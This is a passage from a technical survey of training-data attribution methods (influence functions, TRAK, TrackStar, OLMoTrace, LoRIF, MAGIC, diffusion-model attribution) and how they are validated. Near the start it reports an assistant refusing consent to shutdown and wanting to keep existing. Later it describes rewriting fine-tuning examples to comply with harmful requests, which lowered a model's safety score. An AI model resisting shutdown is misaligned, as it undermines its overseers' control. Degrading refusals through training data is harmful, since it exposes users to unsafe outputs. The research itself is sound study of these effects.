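The size of the individual scores is more informative. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7, while a score of 0.1 means that it would raise that probability by only about 10%. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries plotted. The responses were far too improbable for one such sequence to account for them, so many sequences must have contributed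 to each.

### More abstract sources in larger models

In one query, the assistant did not consent to being shut down and said it wanted to keep existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences shared short phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but were mostly unrelated to its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction story in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

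A word problem about selling hair clips gave a similar contrast. The example shown for the smallest model was a legal passage about the clips that hold a lift in place, while the most influential sequence for the largest was a worked trigonometry problem. For the assistant's comic account of Justin Bieber's achievements as prime minister of Canada, the small model's top 50 sequences all contained keywords from the text, such as the band name Nickelback. The large model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news articles and parodies.

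Influence between languages was also stronger in larger models. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English sequences with the most influence on each of two English queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence increased steadily with model size.

These comparisons rest on few queries, and the published examples are not always the top-ranked ones. Grosse and colleagues skipped sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. These sequences often looked irrelevant, and the team could not tell whether they reflected errors or real influence. The team also chose some lower-ranked examples because they were interesting. Still, the trend towards more abstract sources is consistent across very different tasks.

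EK-FAC can also divide a sequence's influence among the model's layers. In the largest model, the influence was on average spread almost evenly across the layers. Calculations restricted to the middle layers tended to find the most abstract connections, while those restricted to the lower or upper layers tended to find shared wording. Earlier work that used only the last layer to save time would therefore have missed much of this influence.

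### The order of words

Training sequences strongly influenced a factual answer only when the description came before the name. Grosse and colleagues invented a country, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and asked the model to complete a sentence with the president's name. Synthetic training sequences that mentioned the office before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded. When the name came first, the influence was much weaker, and deleting the description of the office did not weaken it further. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone, and the sequence had not taught the model who held the office.

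Translation showed the same pattern. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, a training sequence with the English first had an influence of 0.116. Putting the Mandarin first reduced it to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for a sequence with no English.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the model represents text it has already read in its lower layers and text it is about to predict in its upper layers. If so, training on a sentence in one order would update the wrong layers for predicting it in the other order. Their experiment measures influence only near the finished model, so it can't rule out that a full training run would teach the connection in both directions.

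### Copied or composed

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains that if a model splices its responses together from training passages, the most influential sequences should contain thoughts nearly identical to those in the response. Grosse and colleagues found no clear cases of such splicing in the assistant's ordinary responses. The keyword filter should have made copies easy to find, because a copied passage shares most of its words with the original.

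They also checked that the method could detect copying. For six queries that asked for famous passages, the top sequences always contained the exact text. The highest score for a Gettysburg Address passage was 0.452, but the highest for the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* was only 0.009. One likely reason is that so many documents quote the sentence that another copy makes little difference, as with the duplicated texts in the retraining experiments. Without a check of the text itself, a low score is therefore weak evidence against copying.

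The evidence indicates that most of the responses examined were not close copies of training text, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to them. When the assistant played a dangerous AI, the training sequences that most influenced the largest model's response were almost all articles about the risks of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues interpret this as imitation at a high level of abstraction and consider it weak evidence against sophisticated planning.

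### Storing projected gradients

Grosse and colleagues have to recompute the training gradients for every new batch of queries. Computing them once and storing them would avoid this, but a full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Random projection makes storage feasible by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter vector. The influence formula uses dot products between gradients, and dot products between the shorter vectors approximate these.

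*TRAK* (2023) uses this approach and estimates the curvature matrix from the short gradients, which makes it small enough to invert. In one test, it fine-tunes a language model on short encyclopedia abstracts, identifies facts that the model could state only after this training, and looks for the abstracts responsible.

The random matrix can be enormous. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a gradient of almost 17 million numbers, and reducing it to 4,096 numbers takes a random matrix with about 69 billion entries. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGRA, which instead uses two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the sensitivities of its outputs. Projecting each side to 64 dimensions also gives 4,096 numbers but needs only about 524,000 random entries. The work aimed to find a way to credit or pay the people whose data trained a model, and it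 describes its results as showing the "initial potential" of such a system.

### TrackStar

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied stored gradients to a full pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes over the English part of C4, which contains 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, reduces each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, and the stored gradients take up 87 terabytes.

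TrackStar first divides each component of the gradient by its typical size, which the training algorithm had already estimated, and then applies the random projection. Its curvature correction uses gradients from both the queries and the training data, which reduces the weight of anything the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template. Finally, TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length to prevent long passages with large gradients from dominating the results.

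These details matter much more at scale. TRAK scored 0.401 out of 1 at finding sentences that support a fact when choosing from 300 candidates for each fact, but 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates. Success on a small test is therefore a poor guide to how an attribution method will perform on a real corpus.

Chang and colleagues devised the tail-patch test because retraining the model without selected passages would have taken too much compute. The test trains the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measures how much the probability of the target answer changes. The score is the average of this change over the top ten passages for each of 5,415 facts.

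They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives rare words more weight, and Gecko, which searches for texts with similar meanings. They also tested two simplified versions of TrackStar, one without the projected curvature correction and the other without both that correction and the scaling to equal length.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
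|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar without correction or scaling | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| TrackStar without correction | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. Keyword search sometimes finds the wrong passages, but a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences shows that this doesn't fully explain the difference. Training on sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

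Some of the passages that don't state the fact still have an understandable connection to it. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, an American professor, and it may have strengthened an association between the name and Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results look like noise. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and video games.

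The tail-patch test probably favours TrackStar, because the influence formula also describes the effect of a small gradient step from the finished model. The test also measures a passage's effect on the finished model rather than its contribution during training. If the model learned a fact early from passages that state it, another step on one of them may change little. Chang and colleagues suspect this happens with very common facts. The two kinds of passage do differ in their effect at the end of training, but the test doesn't identify which ones the model originally learned the fact from.

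The gap narrowed as models became larger and trained on more text, but it remained even for the largest model. As it narrowed, TrackStar's top results included more passages that state the fact, which suggests that better models rely more on direct evidence.

### Searching for matching text

Plain text search can cover far more data than any of these methods. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that compares a response from the OLMo language models with all 4.6 trillion tokens of their training data, almost 30 times the size of TrackStar's corpus. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds for a response of average length and runs without graphics processors.

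The program is fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. To find the longest match for a piece of the response, the program looks up where that piece would fall in the list. The longest match must start at one of the two positions on either side of that point, so a single lookup is enough.

The program repeats this for every starting point in the response, then keeps the matches least likely to occur by chance, given how common their tokens are. For a response of 458 tokens, it keeps at most 23 matches. The program then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25. In one example, it traced a calculation in a competition mathematics problem to an identical line in the fine-tuning data.

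Liu and colleagues warn that a match should not be taken as a cause of the output, or even as supporting evidence for it. OLMoTrace also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another search method on a 100-point measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves only short fragments that many programs share. In contrast, when Grosse and colleagues disguised the variable names in a search algorithm, the most influential sequences for their largest model included an ordinary implementation in another programming language.

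Text search is better for finding copied passages, and it is the only one of these methods that already works on trillions of tokens. Influence functions are more useful when the source may share an idea or structure with the output but not its wording.

### Reaching 70 billion parameters

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) extended the use of stored gradients to Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and the 3.8 million examples used to fine-tune it. They found that LoGRA could spend 96% of its query time loading gradients from disk. Storing fewer numbers per gradient speeds up loading but makes the influence estimates less accurate.

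LoRIF reduces storage by keeping each layer's projected gradient as one column and one row, whose product approximates the full matrix. In the largest layers of OLMo-3-7B, a smaller model in the same experiments, LoGRA stores each projected gradient as an 86 by 32 matrix of 2,752 numbers, while LoRIF stores 118 numbers. Across the whole model, LoRIF reduced storage from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes and the time for 1,000 queries from 13 minutes to 36 seconds. The tail-patch score fell from 0.546% to 0.495%.

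The approximation is crude. In OLMo-3-7B, a single column and row captured less than 40% of the squared size of a typical gradient. But storing fewer numbers allows a much larger projection. A gradient projected to 688 by 256 has 176,128 numbers, but LoRIF stores it as 944, compared with LoGRA's 2,752. The larger projection raised the tail-patch score to 0.986%.

A larger projection also needs a larger curvature matrix, with about 31 billion entries for one of these layers. LoRIF keeps only the few hundred directions in which the training gradients vary most and treats the curvature in the others as a constant. A standard algebraic identity then gives the inverse without building the full matrix.

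The results for Apertus-70B were better than LoGRA's on every measure:

| Method | Stored gradients | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 seconds | 0.177% |
| LoRIF, smaller projection | 334 GiB | 223 seconds | 0.262% |
| LoRIF, larger projection | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds | 0.391% |

These tail-patch scores aren't comparable with TrackStar's because Li and colleagues trained on the top examples together in one step and chose their own learning rate. They justify the test with experiments on the small model GPT-2, where it ranked gradient-based methods in much the same order as retraining did. The two rankings differed mainly on a similarity-based method, which supports the suspicion that the tail-patch test favours gradient-based methods. In a separate leave-one-out test on GPT-2, LoRIF's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with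 the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA's.

The top results for Apertus-70B were also only moderately relevant to a reader. On a scale from 1 to 5, another language model rated their relevance at 2.91 on average, compared with 2.24 for LoGRA's.

LoRIF makes repeated queries more efficient but still has to compute every training gradient once. For Apertus-70B with the smaller projection, this took 185 hours on two graphics processors. The fine-tuning examples, cut to 512 tokens each, totalled at most 1.9 billion tokens. At that rate, processing the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches would take the same two processors about 50 years.

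## Checking influence scores by leaving examples out of GPT-2

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct check on an influence score. Li and colleagues used it to check LoRIF and LoGRA on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), with a training set small enough to allow thousands of runs.

### Fifty removals and fifty seeds

The training set had 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues picked 50 of them at random before computing any scores, so the test doesn't favour sequences that either method ranks highly. They trained one model on the full set and 50 more models, each with one of the chosen sequences left out. They trained these 51 models with each of 50 random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the data, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

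All 51 models with the same seed started from the same parameters and went through the data in the same order. Removing a sequence reduced its batch from eight sequences to seven and left the other batches unchanged. If the gap had been filled from the next batch, every later sequence would have moved up one place, and the models would have differed for reasons unrelated to the missing sequence's content.

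Li and colleagues used 487 passages from outside the training set as queries. For each query, they measured the effect of a removal as the rise in the query's loss, averaged over the 50 seeds. They also averaged the influence scores over the 50 complete models. They compared the two rankings of the 50 removals using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation over all queries was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

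The scores therefore contain information about single removals, but they predict the effect of any particular one only roughly. LoRIF's small advantage is also less certain than the non-overlapping 95% intervals (0.385 to 0.408 and 0.353 to 0.377) suggest, because the intervals only account for the choice of queries. All the queries share the same 50 removed sequences, and a different 50 might have given a different gap.

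### Removing the highest and lowest scores

Li and colleagues also removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring sequences for each of ten queries from the full training set of 232,585 sequences, and retrained with three seeds. They measured the query's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as the model predicts the text less well. The table shows the average change in perplexity from a model trained on the full set.

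| Sequences removed | Highest, LoRIF | Highest, LoGRA | Lowest, LoRIF | Lowest, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Each model made three passes over its data, so a smaller training set also meant fewer training steps, which may account for part of each change in perplexity. But removing the highest-scoring quarter of sequences shortened training as much as removing the lowest-scoring quarter, and perplexity moved in opposite directions. The scores must therefore separate sequences that help with a query from sequences that hurt.

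The comparison between the methods is weaker because it uses only ten queries. When Li and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples, LoRIF's advantage was clearly distinguishable from zero only at 25%. When they removed the lowest-scoring examples, it was distinguishable at all sizes except 128.

### The linear datamodelling score

Researchers more often check attribution methods with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which *TRAK* introduced. For one query, the calculation has four steps:

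1. Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, typically containing half of it each.
2. Train several models on each subset, with different seeds, and average their outputs on the query.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the $M$ subsets.

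The reported LDS is the average over many queries.

The LDS became the usual test largely because each retrained model provides more information. Leaving out one example tests only that example's score and barely changes the model's output, while training models on random halves of the data tests all the scores together and produces outputs that differ much more. The same models can also be reused for every query, as in subset retraining for memorisation. Li and colleagues trained 500 models, using 100 subsets with five seeds each, to test the scores for all 232,585 sequences. Their leave-one-out test took five times as many runs to test the scores for 50 sequences.

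A high LDS doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are right, because one or two large influences can determine most of the result. For the bell curve fitted to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, with the output 1 as the query and the ten possible pairs as the subsets, the influence formula has an LDS of 0.97. Giving 14 a score of −1 and every other point a score of 0 still results in an LDS of 0.86, even though these scores don't rank the other four points.

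On GPT-2, LoRIF had an LDS of 0.343 and LoGRA had 0.312, the same order as in the leave-one-out test. TrackStar scored 0.262. EK-FAC, which uses full rather than compressed gradients, scored highest at 0.394, but it took 20 hours for the 487 queries, while LoRIF took under five minutes. A dot product of compressed gradients, with no correction for curvature, scored only 0.058.

### How retraining noise lowers the score

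Retraining noise, the variation between models trained on the same data with different seeds, lowers the LDS of every method, including a perfect one. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measures the size of this effect.

Suppose that the average output over all possible seeds varies between subsets with variance $\sigma_F^2$, and that retraining on one subset adds noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Averaging $R$ seeds reduces the noise variance to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged. But it increases the variance of the outputs, and a correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Writing $\nu = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ for the noise ratio, we get

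$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/R}}.$$

This formula is for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Vary and colleagues found that the rank correlation differed from it by at most about 0.02 in their experiments, so the formula is a good guide to the LDS too. The table gives their noise ratios and the formula's results for a true correlation of 0.5.

| Model | Noise ratio | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
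|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| BERT, a language model used as a classifier | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The two language models probably have less noise because every run started from the same pretrained model. The image classifier trained from scratch, so each seed also gave it different initial parameters.

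Retraining noise is unlikely to explain why LoRIF's LDS is only 0.343. With five seeds and GPT-2's noise ratio of 0.39, correcting for noise would raise the LDS to 0.36. Even with the image classifier's ratio, it would rise only to 0.45, so most of the shortfall must come from the influence scores.

Noise is a much bigger problem when models each lack one example than when they are trained on random halves of the data. If influences are additive, the variance between models trained on random halves of $N$ examples is $N/4$ times the variance between models that each lack one example. Vary and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment had 4,656 training passages, so a noise ratio of 0.39 for halves would become about 450 for single removals. With independent seeds, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.02 with one seed and 0.16 when averaged over fifty.

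Li and colleagues obtained much higher correlations, probably because they compared models that shared a seed. Models with the same seed share much of their noise, which cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. Some noise must remain, so the true agreement between LoRIF's scores and the effects of removing single examples could be higher than 0.40.

Vary and colleagues also correct the LDS for noise without averaging it all away. They train at least two models on each subset, estimate the noise variance from the differences between those models, and subtract it from the variance of the outputs. This reproduced the usual five-seed score, at the same accuracy, with two to five times fewer retrained models.

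Using few subsets creates a separate bias, because rank correlations from small samples tend to be too low. For bell-shaped data with a true correlation of 0.40, the estimate averages about 0.32 with four subsets and almost exactly 0.40 with 100. A classical correction removes this bias. With the correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate an LDS for the image classifier as 96 did without it.

### Predicting a shift in the distribution of models

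Retraining noise also makes it unclear what an influence score should predict. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing an example shifts this distribution, and they argue that influence functions predict this shift better than they predict the change in any one model.

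Their argument starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows a training run step by step and tracks how the parameters would respond to a small change in one example's weight. For the five-point bell curve, let $m_t$ be the mean after $t$ steps of gradient descent with a step size of one half (0, 2, 3, 3.5 and so on), and let $r_t$ be its sensitivity to the weight of the point 14. Differentiating the update rule gives

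$$r_{t+1} = \frac{r_t}{2} + \frac{14 - m_t}{10}.$$

The sensitivity starts at 0, rises to 1.4, 1.9, 2.05 and 2.075, then settles at 2, which is the shift in the mean that the influence formula gives for 14.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that something similar happens in neural networks, even when the loss has many minima. The main conditions are that the training steps shrink at a suitable rate and that training converges to one of the minima. The two methods may still differ in directions where the loss is flat. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between them rose to about 90% late in training. Large language models are usually not trained to convergence, so the theorem only indirectly supports using influence functions on them.

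The distributional view explains why some earlier leave-one-out tests found correlations near zero between predicted and measured outputs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues repeated such a test and also found almost no correlation for individual models. When they averaged both the predictions and the measurements over many seeds, they found a strong correlation. They conclude that leave-one-out testing works but is noisy.

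Averaging the scores over seeds also helped in a practical task. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 5,000 of a classifier's training images, choosing those whose removal should most reduce its loss on new images. Choosing the images by scores averaged over ten models improved accuracy more, on average, than choosing a separate set for each model by its own scores.

Removing a training example can change the distribution of a model's predictions in ways other than shifting the average. In a curve-fitting example, removing one point moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from seed to seed. The LDS misses this kind of influence because it compares averages.

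### Differentiating through one training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predict changes in one particular model instead of an average over possible models. They fix the initial parameters and the data order, so training on the same examples always produces the same model. They then calculate exactly how the query's loss would respond to a small change in each training example's weight.

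MAGIC works backwards from the end of training, starting with how sensitive the query's loss is to the final parameters. For each earlier step, it reloads the saved state and the batch, records how much each example in the batch contributed, and works out how sensitive the loss is to the previous state. One pass back through training gives the influence of every training example on one query, whereas the forward recursion for the bell curve follows one training example at a time.

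When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses almost exactly, not just their order. Its predictions were less accurate when they removed as much as 20% of the data, because it uses a straight-line approximation from the original model and the true response curves away from that line.

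The comparison is somewhat unfair to the existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, because they are designed to predict the average over seeds. Even a perfect prediction of that average would miss some of the variation in a single fixed run.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues are sceptical of predictions for a fixed seed. Training can be chaotic, so a small change may produce a very different model, and removing an example normally shifts all the later batches. MAGIC avoids this shift by keeping each removed example in its batch with a weight of zero. It still needs smooth training, in which small changes to the examples' weights have a predictable effect, and many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training usually bring a model to a smooth region. MAGIC can start from there, but it then misses the influence of earlier training.

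Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one query, this can be less than TRAK or EK-FAC requires, but 487 queries would take as much compute as roughly 1,500 to 2,400 training runs.

### The dispute over influence functions in deep networks

Criticism of influence functions began with image classifiers. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones. Accuracy also depended on the choice of test image and on weight decay, a training penalty that keeps parameters small. The estimates were very imprecise on ImageNet, the largest dataset they tried.

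In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) replied that the cause of this fragility was still unclear. They re-examined the procedures used to validate the estimates, beginning with models simple enough to satisfy the theory's assumptions. Retraining noise can completely hide a good estimate, which is a reason to distrust some of those procedures.

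A different reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, who argued that the usual formula describes the penalised adjustment that Grosse and colleagues later used to check their scores, not the effect of retraining. With finished parameters $\hat\theta$, the adjusted parameters minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2 + \epsilon L(z, \theta).$$

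$D_i$, called a Bregman divergence, measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ has moved. For a squared-error loss, it is half the squared change in the prediction and does not depend on the correct answer. Fitting the training data better therefore does not lower the objective, so with $\epsilon = 0$ the model's parameters do not change, even if training stopped early. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes the weight of example $z$.

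*Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped formula is exact for small adjustments of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the same reformulation as a response to the original formula performing poorly in practice.

This reply explains the failures, but it concerns a model that trained on an example and was then adjusted slightly away from it. An artist who asks whether a model needed her work wants to know about a model that never trained on it.

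MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a small amount of training data almost perfectly in deep networks. It uses the same linear approximation as other influence functions, but with an exact derivative for the whole training run. The linear approximation therefore isn't what makes the usual scores inaccurate for small removals. More likely causes are the approximations to the derivative and the difference between adjusting a finished model and training a new one.

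None of these replies fully answers Li and colleagues' objection, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. A score can correctly predict a query's loss but poorly predict what the model will write.

### Rewriting influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores directly on a behaviour called abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or is based on a false premise. For four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 suitable refusals. One of the highest-scoring examples was a refusal to provide a social security number for Alice from Wonderland.

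They then deleted or reweighted 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, taken from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and didn't reliably work better than changing random examples. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

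This contrasts with the group removals from GPT-2, which had clear effects in the predicted directions. One difference is that Li and colleagues measured the loss on the same queries they had used to compute the scores. Luo and colleagues computed scores from the probability of certain refusals, then counted how often the model declined to answer other questions. Their result fits the objection that examples that influence a loss may not influence behaviour in the same way.

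Rewriting the same examples worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept each instruction but replaced the response with a refusal to answer. The table shows how often the models then abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest scores rewritten | Lowest scores rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
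| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Replacing the responses with attempted answers made the models abstain less. Examples from the bottom of the ranking are useful targets because in many of them the original response answered a question that the model should have declined. In one, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar, "or not something you know", and the response compared them.

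The rewriting experiment shows that influence functions can find the examples where a different response would matter. Luo and colleagues compared them with several other ways of selecting examples from the data for OLMo2-1B, including TRAK and a probe of the model's internal representations, and influence functions produced the largest lasting effects. The experiment doesn't validate the scores as estimates of leave-one-out influence, because a new response has a different gradient, so its effect isn't the one the original score predicted.

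However, the change made the models decline more questions they could have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% after the lowest-scoring examples were rewritten.

A second experiment applied the method to refusing harmful requests. Rewriting the examples with the highest influence scores as refusals raised OLMo2-7B's safety score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.792 to 0.880, while rewriting random examples barely changed it. Rewriting examples to comply with harmful requests lowered the safety score on those prompts by nearly the same amount in both cases, to 0.334 for the examples with the highest influence scores and 0.346 for random ones.

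## Attributing images generated by diffusion models

Most influence scores for language models start from the probability of a passage, which the model computes token by token. A diffusion model doesn't provide such a probability for an image, so methods that trace a generated image to training images have to measure something else, and their results depend heavily on what they measure.

### Denoising at different noise levels

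Each training step mixes a picture with random noise. Let $x_0$ be the pixel values of the original picture and $\varepsilon$ a set of random values, one for each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve. The noisy picture at noise level $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest level to nearly 0 at the highest, which is usually level 1,000. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and its output $\varepsilon_\theta$ is an estimate of the noise. The denoising loss is the squared error of this estimate, averaged over noise levels and random draws:

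$$L(x_0, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\big].$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 1, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64 and the noise at that pixel is 0.5. The noisy value is then $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$. If the network estimates the noise at 0.4, the squared error is 0.01, and the estimate of the original value is $(1.1 - 0.6 \times 0.4) / 0.8 = 1.075$.

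Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that high noise levels have more effect on a picture's layout and overall colour, while the lowest affect only small details and textures. A training image could therefore influence the composition of an output but not its brushwork. Averaging gradients over all noise levels can hide this, because gradients at noisier levels can dominate the average, a problem Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*.

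The probability that a diffusion model generates a given image is hard to compute because many sequences of noisy images can lead to the same result. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) explain that the standard theory gives only a lower bound on this probability. It can be calculated exactly for samplers that add no further randomness, but the calculation makes sense only for some kinds of data, and its gradient is hard to obtain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider three substitutes for the probability: the denoising loss, the lower bound, and the probability of the sequence of noisy images that led to the final one. The loss and the lower bound combine the same errors at each noise level but weight them differently.

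### A stand-in that theory doesn't justify

The natural way to adapt TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, is to use the gradient of the denoising loss. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, tried this and then found by accident that other functions worked better. Their method, D-TRAK, computes the scores of all the training images for a query $q$ as

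$$\phi(q)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top,$$

where $\phi(q)$ is the query's compressed gradient and $\Phi$ has one row for each training image's compressed gradient. In place of the loss, D-TRAK can differentiate $\lVert \varepsilon_\theta \rVert^2$, the squared size of the network's output. This function doesn't compare the output with the true noise at all, so it contains no information about whether the network is right.

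Zheng and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-2, a two-category subset of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They measured the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of retrained models. With gradients from 1,000 noise levels, the substitute raised the LDS for generated images from 0.155 to 0.239. With only ten levels, it scored 0.162, slightly better than the true loss with 1,000. The outputs being predicted were the retrained models' true denoising losses, so the substitute's gradients predicted the true loss better than the true loss's own gradients did.

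Zheng and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. One possibility is that the loss gradient depends too much on the particular random noise. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, the two gradients are

$$\nabla\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2 = -2J^\top(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta), \qquad \nabla\lVert \varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2 = 2J^\top \varepsilon_\theta.$$

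In a well-trained network, the error $\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta$ is mostly noise that the network could not have inferred from the image. The loss gradient contains this error as a factor, so its direction is partly random. The substitute avoids this randomness.

### A common formula for the gradient methods

Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that TRAK and D-TRAK are versions of one influence formula with different choices for its parts:

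$$\text{influence}(z \to q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(q, \theta)^\top (C + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

Here $m$ is the quantity measured on the query, $C$ approximates the curvature of the training loss, and $\lambda$ is the damping. D-TRAK changes the loss and the measurement, which also changes $C$ because both TRAK methods estimate curvature from the same gradients.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the true loss and improved the curvature estimate instead. They used a Gauss-Newton matrix, which is exact if the network's output is linear in its parameters. The TRAK estimate relies on a stronger assumption, that the exponential of the negative loss is linear. To make the matrix manageable, they used EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation that Grosse and colleagues used for language models. The low-rank compression from that work suited diffusion gradients poorly, so they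 stored the gradients at lower numerical precision.

The table gives the LDS for predicting the denoising loss of generated images. ArtBench is a collection of artworks. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions, and is used here to measure how similar two pictures are. "One retrained model" means training a new model on each subset and using its loss as the prediction.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench |
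|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.052 |
| TRAK | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.098 |
| D-TRAK | 0.209 | 0.154 | 0.138 |
| EK-FAC influence | 0.267 | 0.226 | 0.169 |
| One retrained model | 0.503 | 0.412 | 0.213 |

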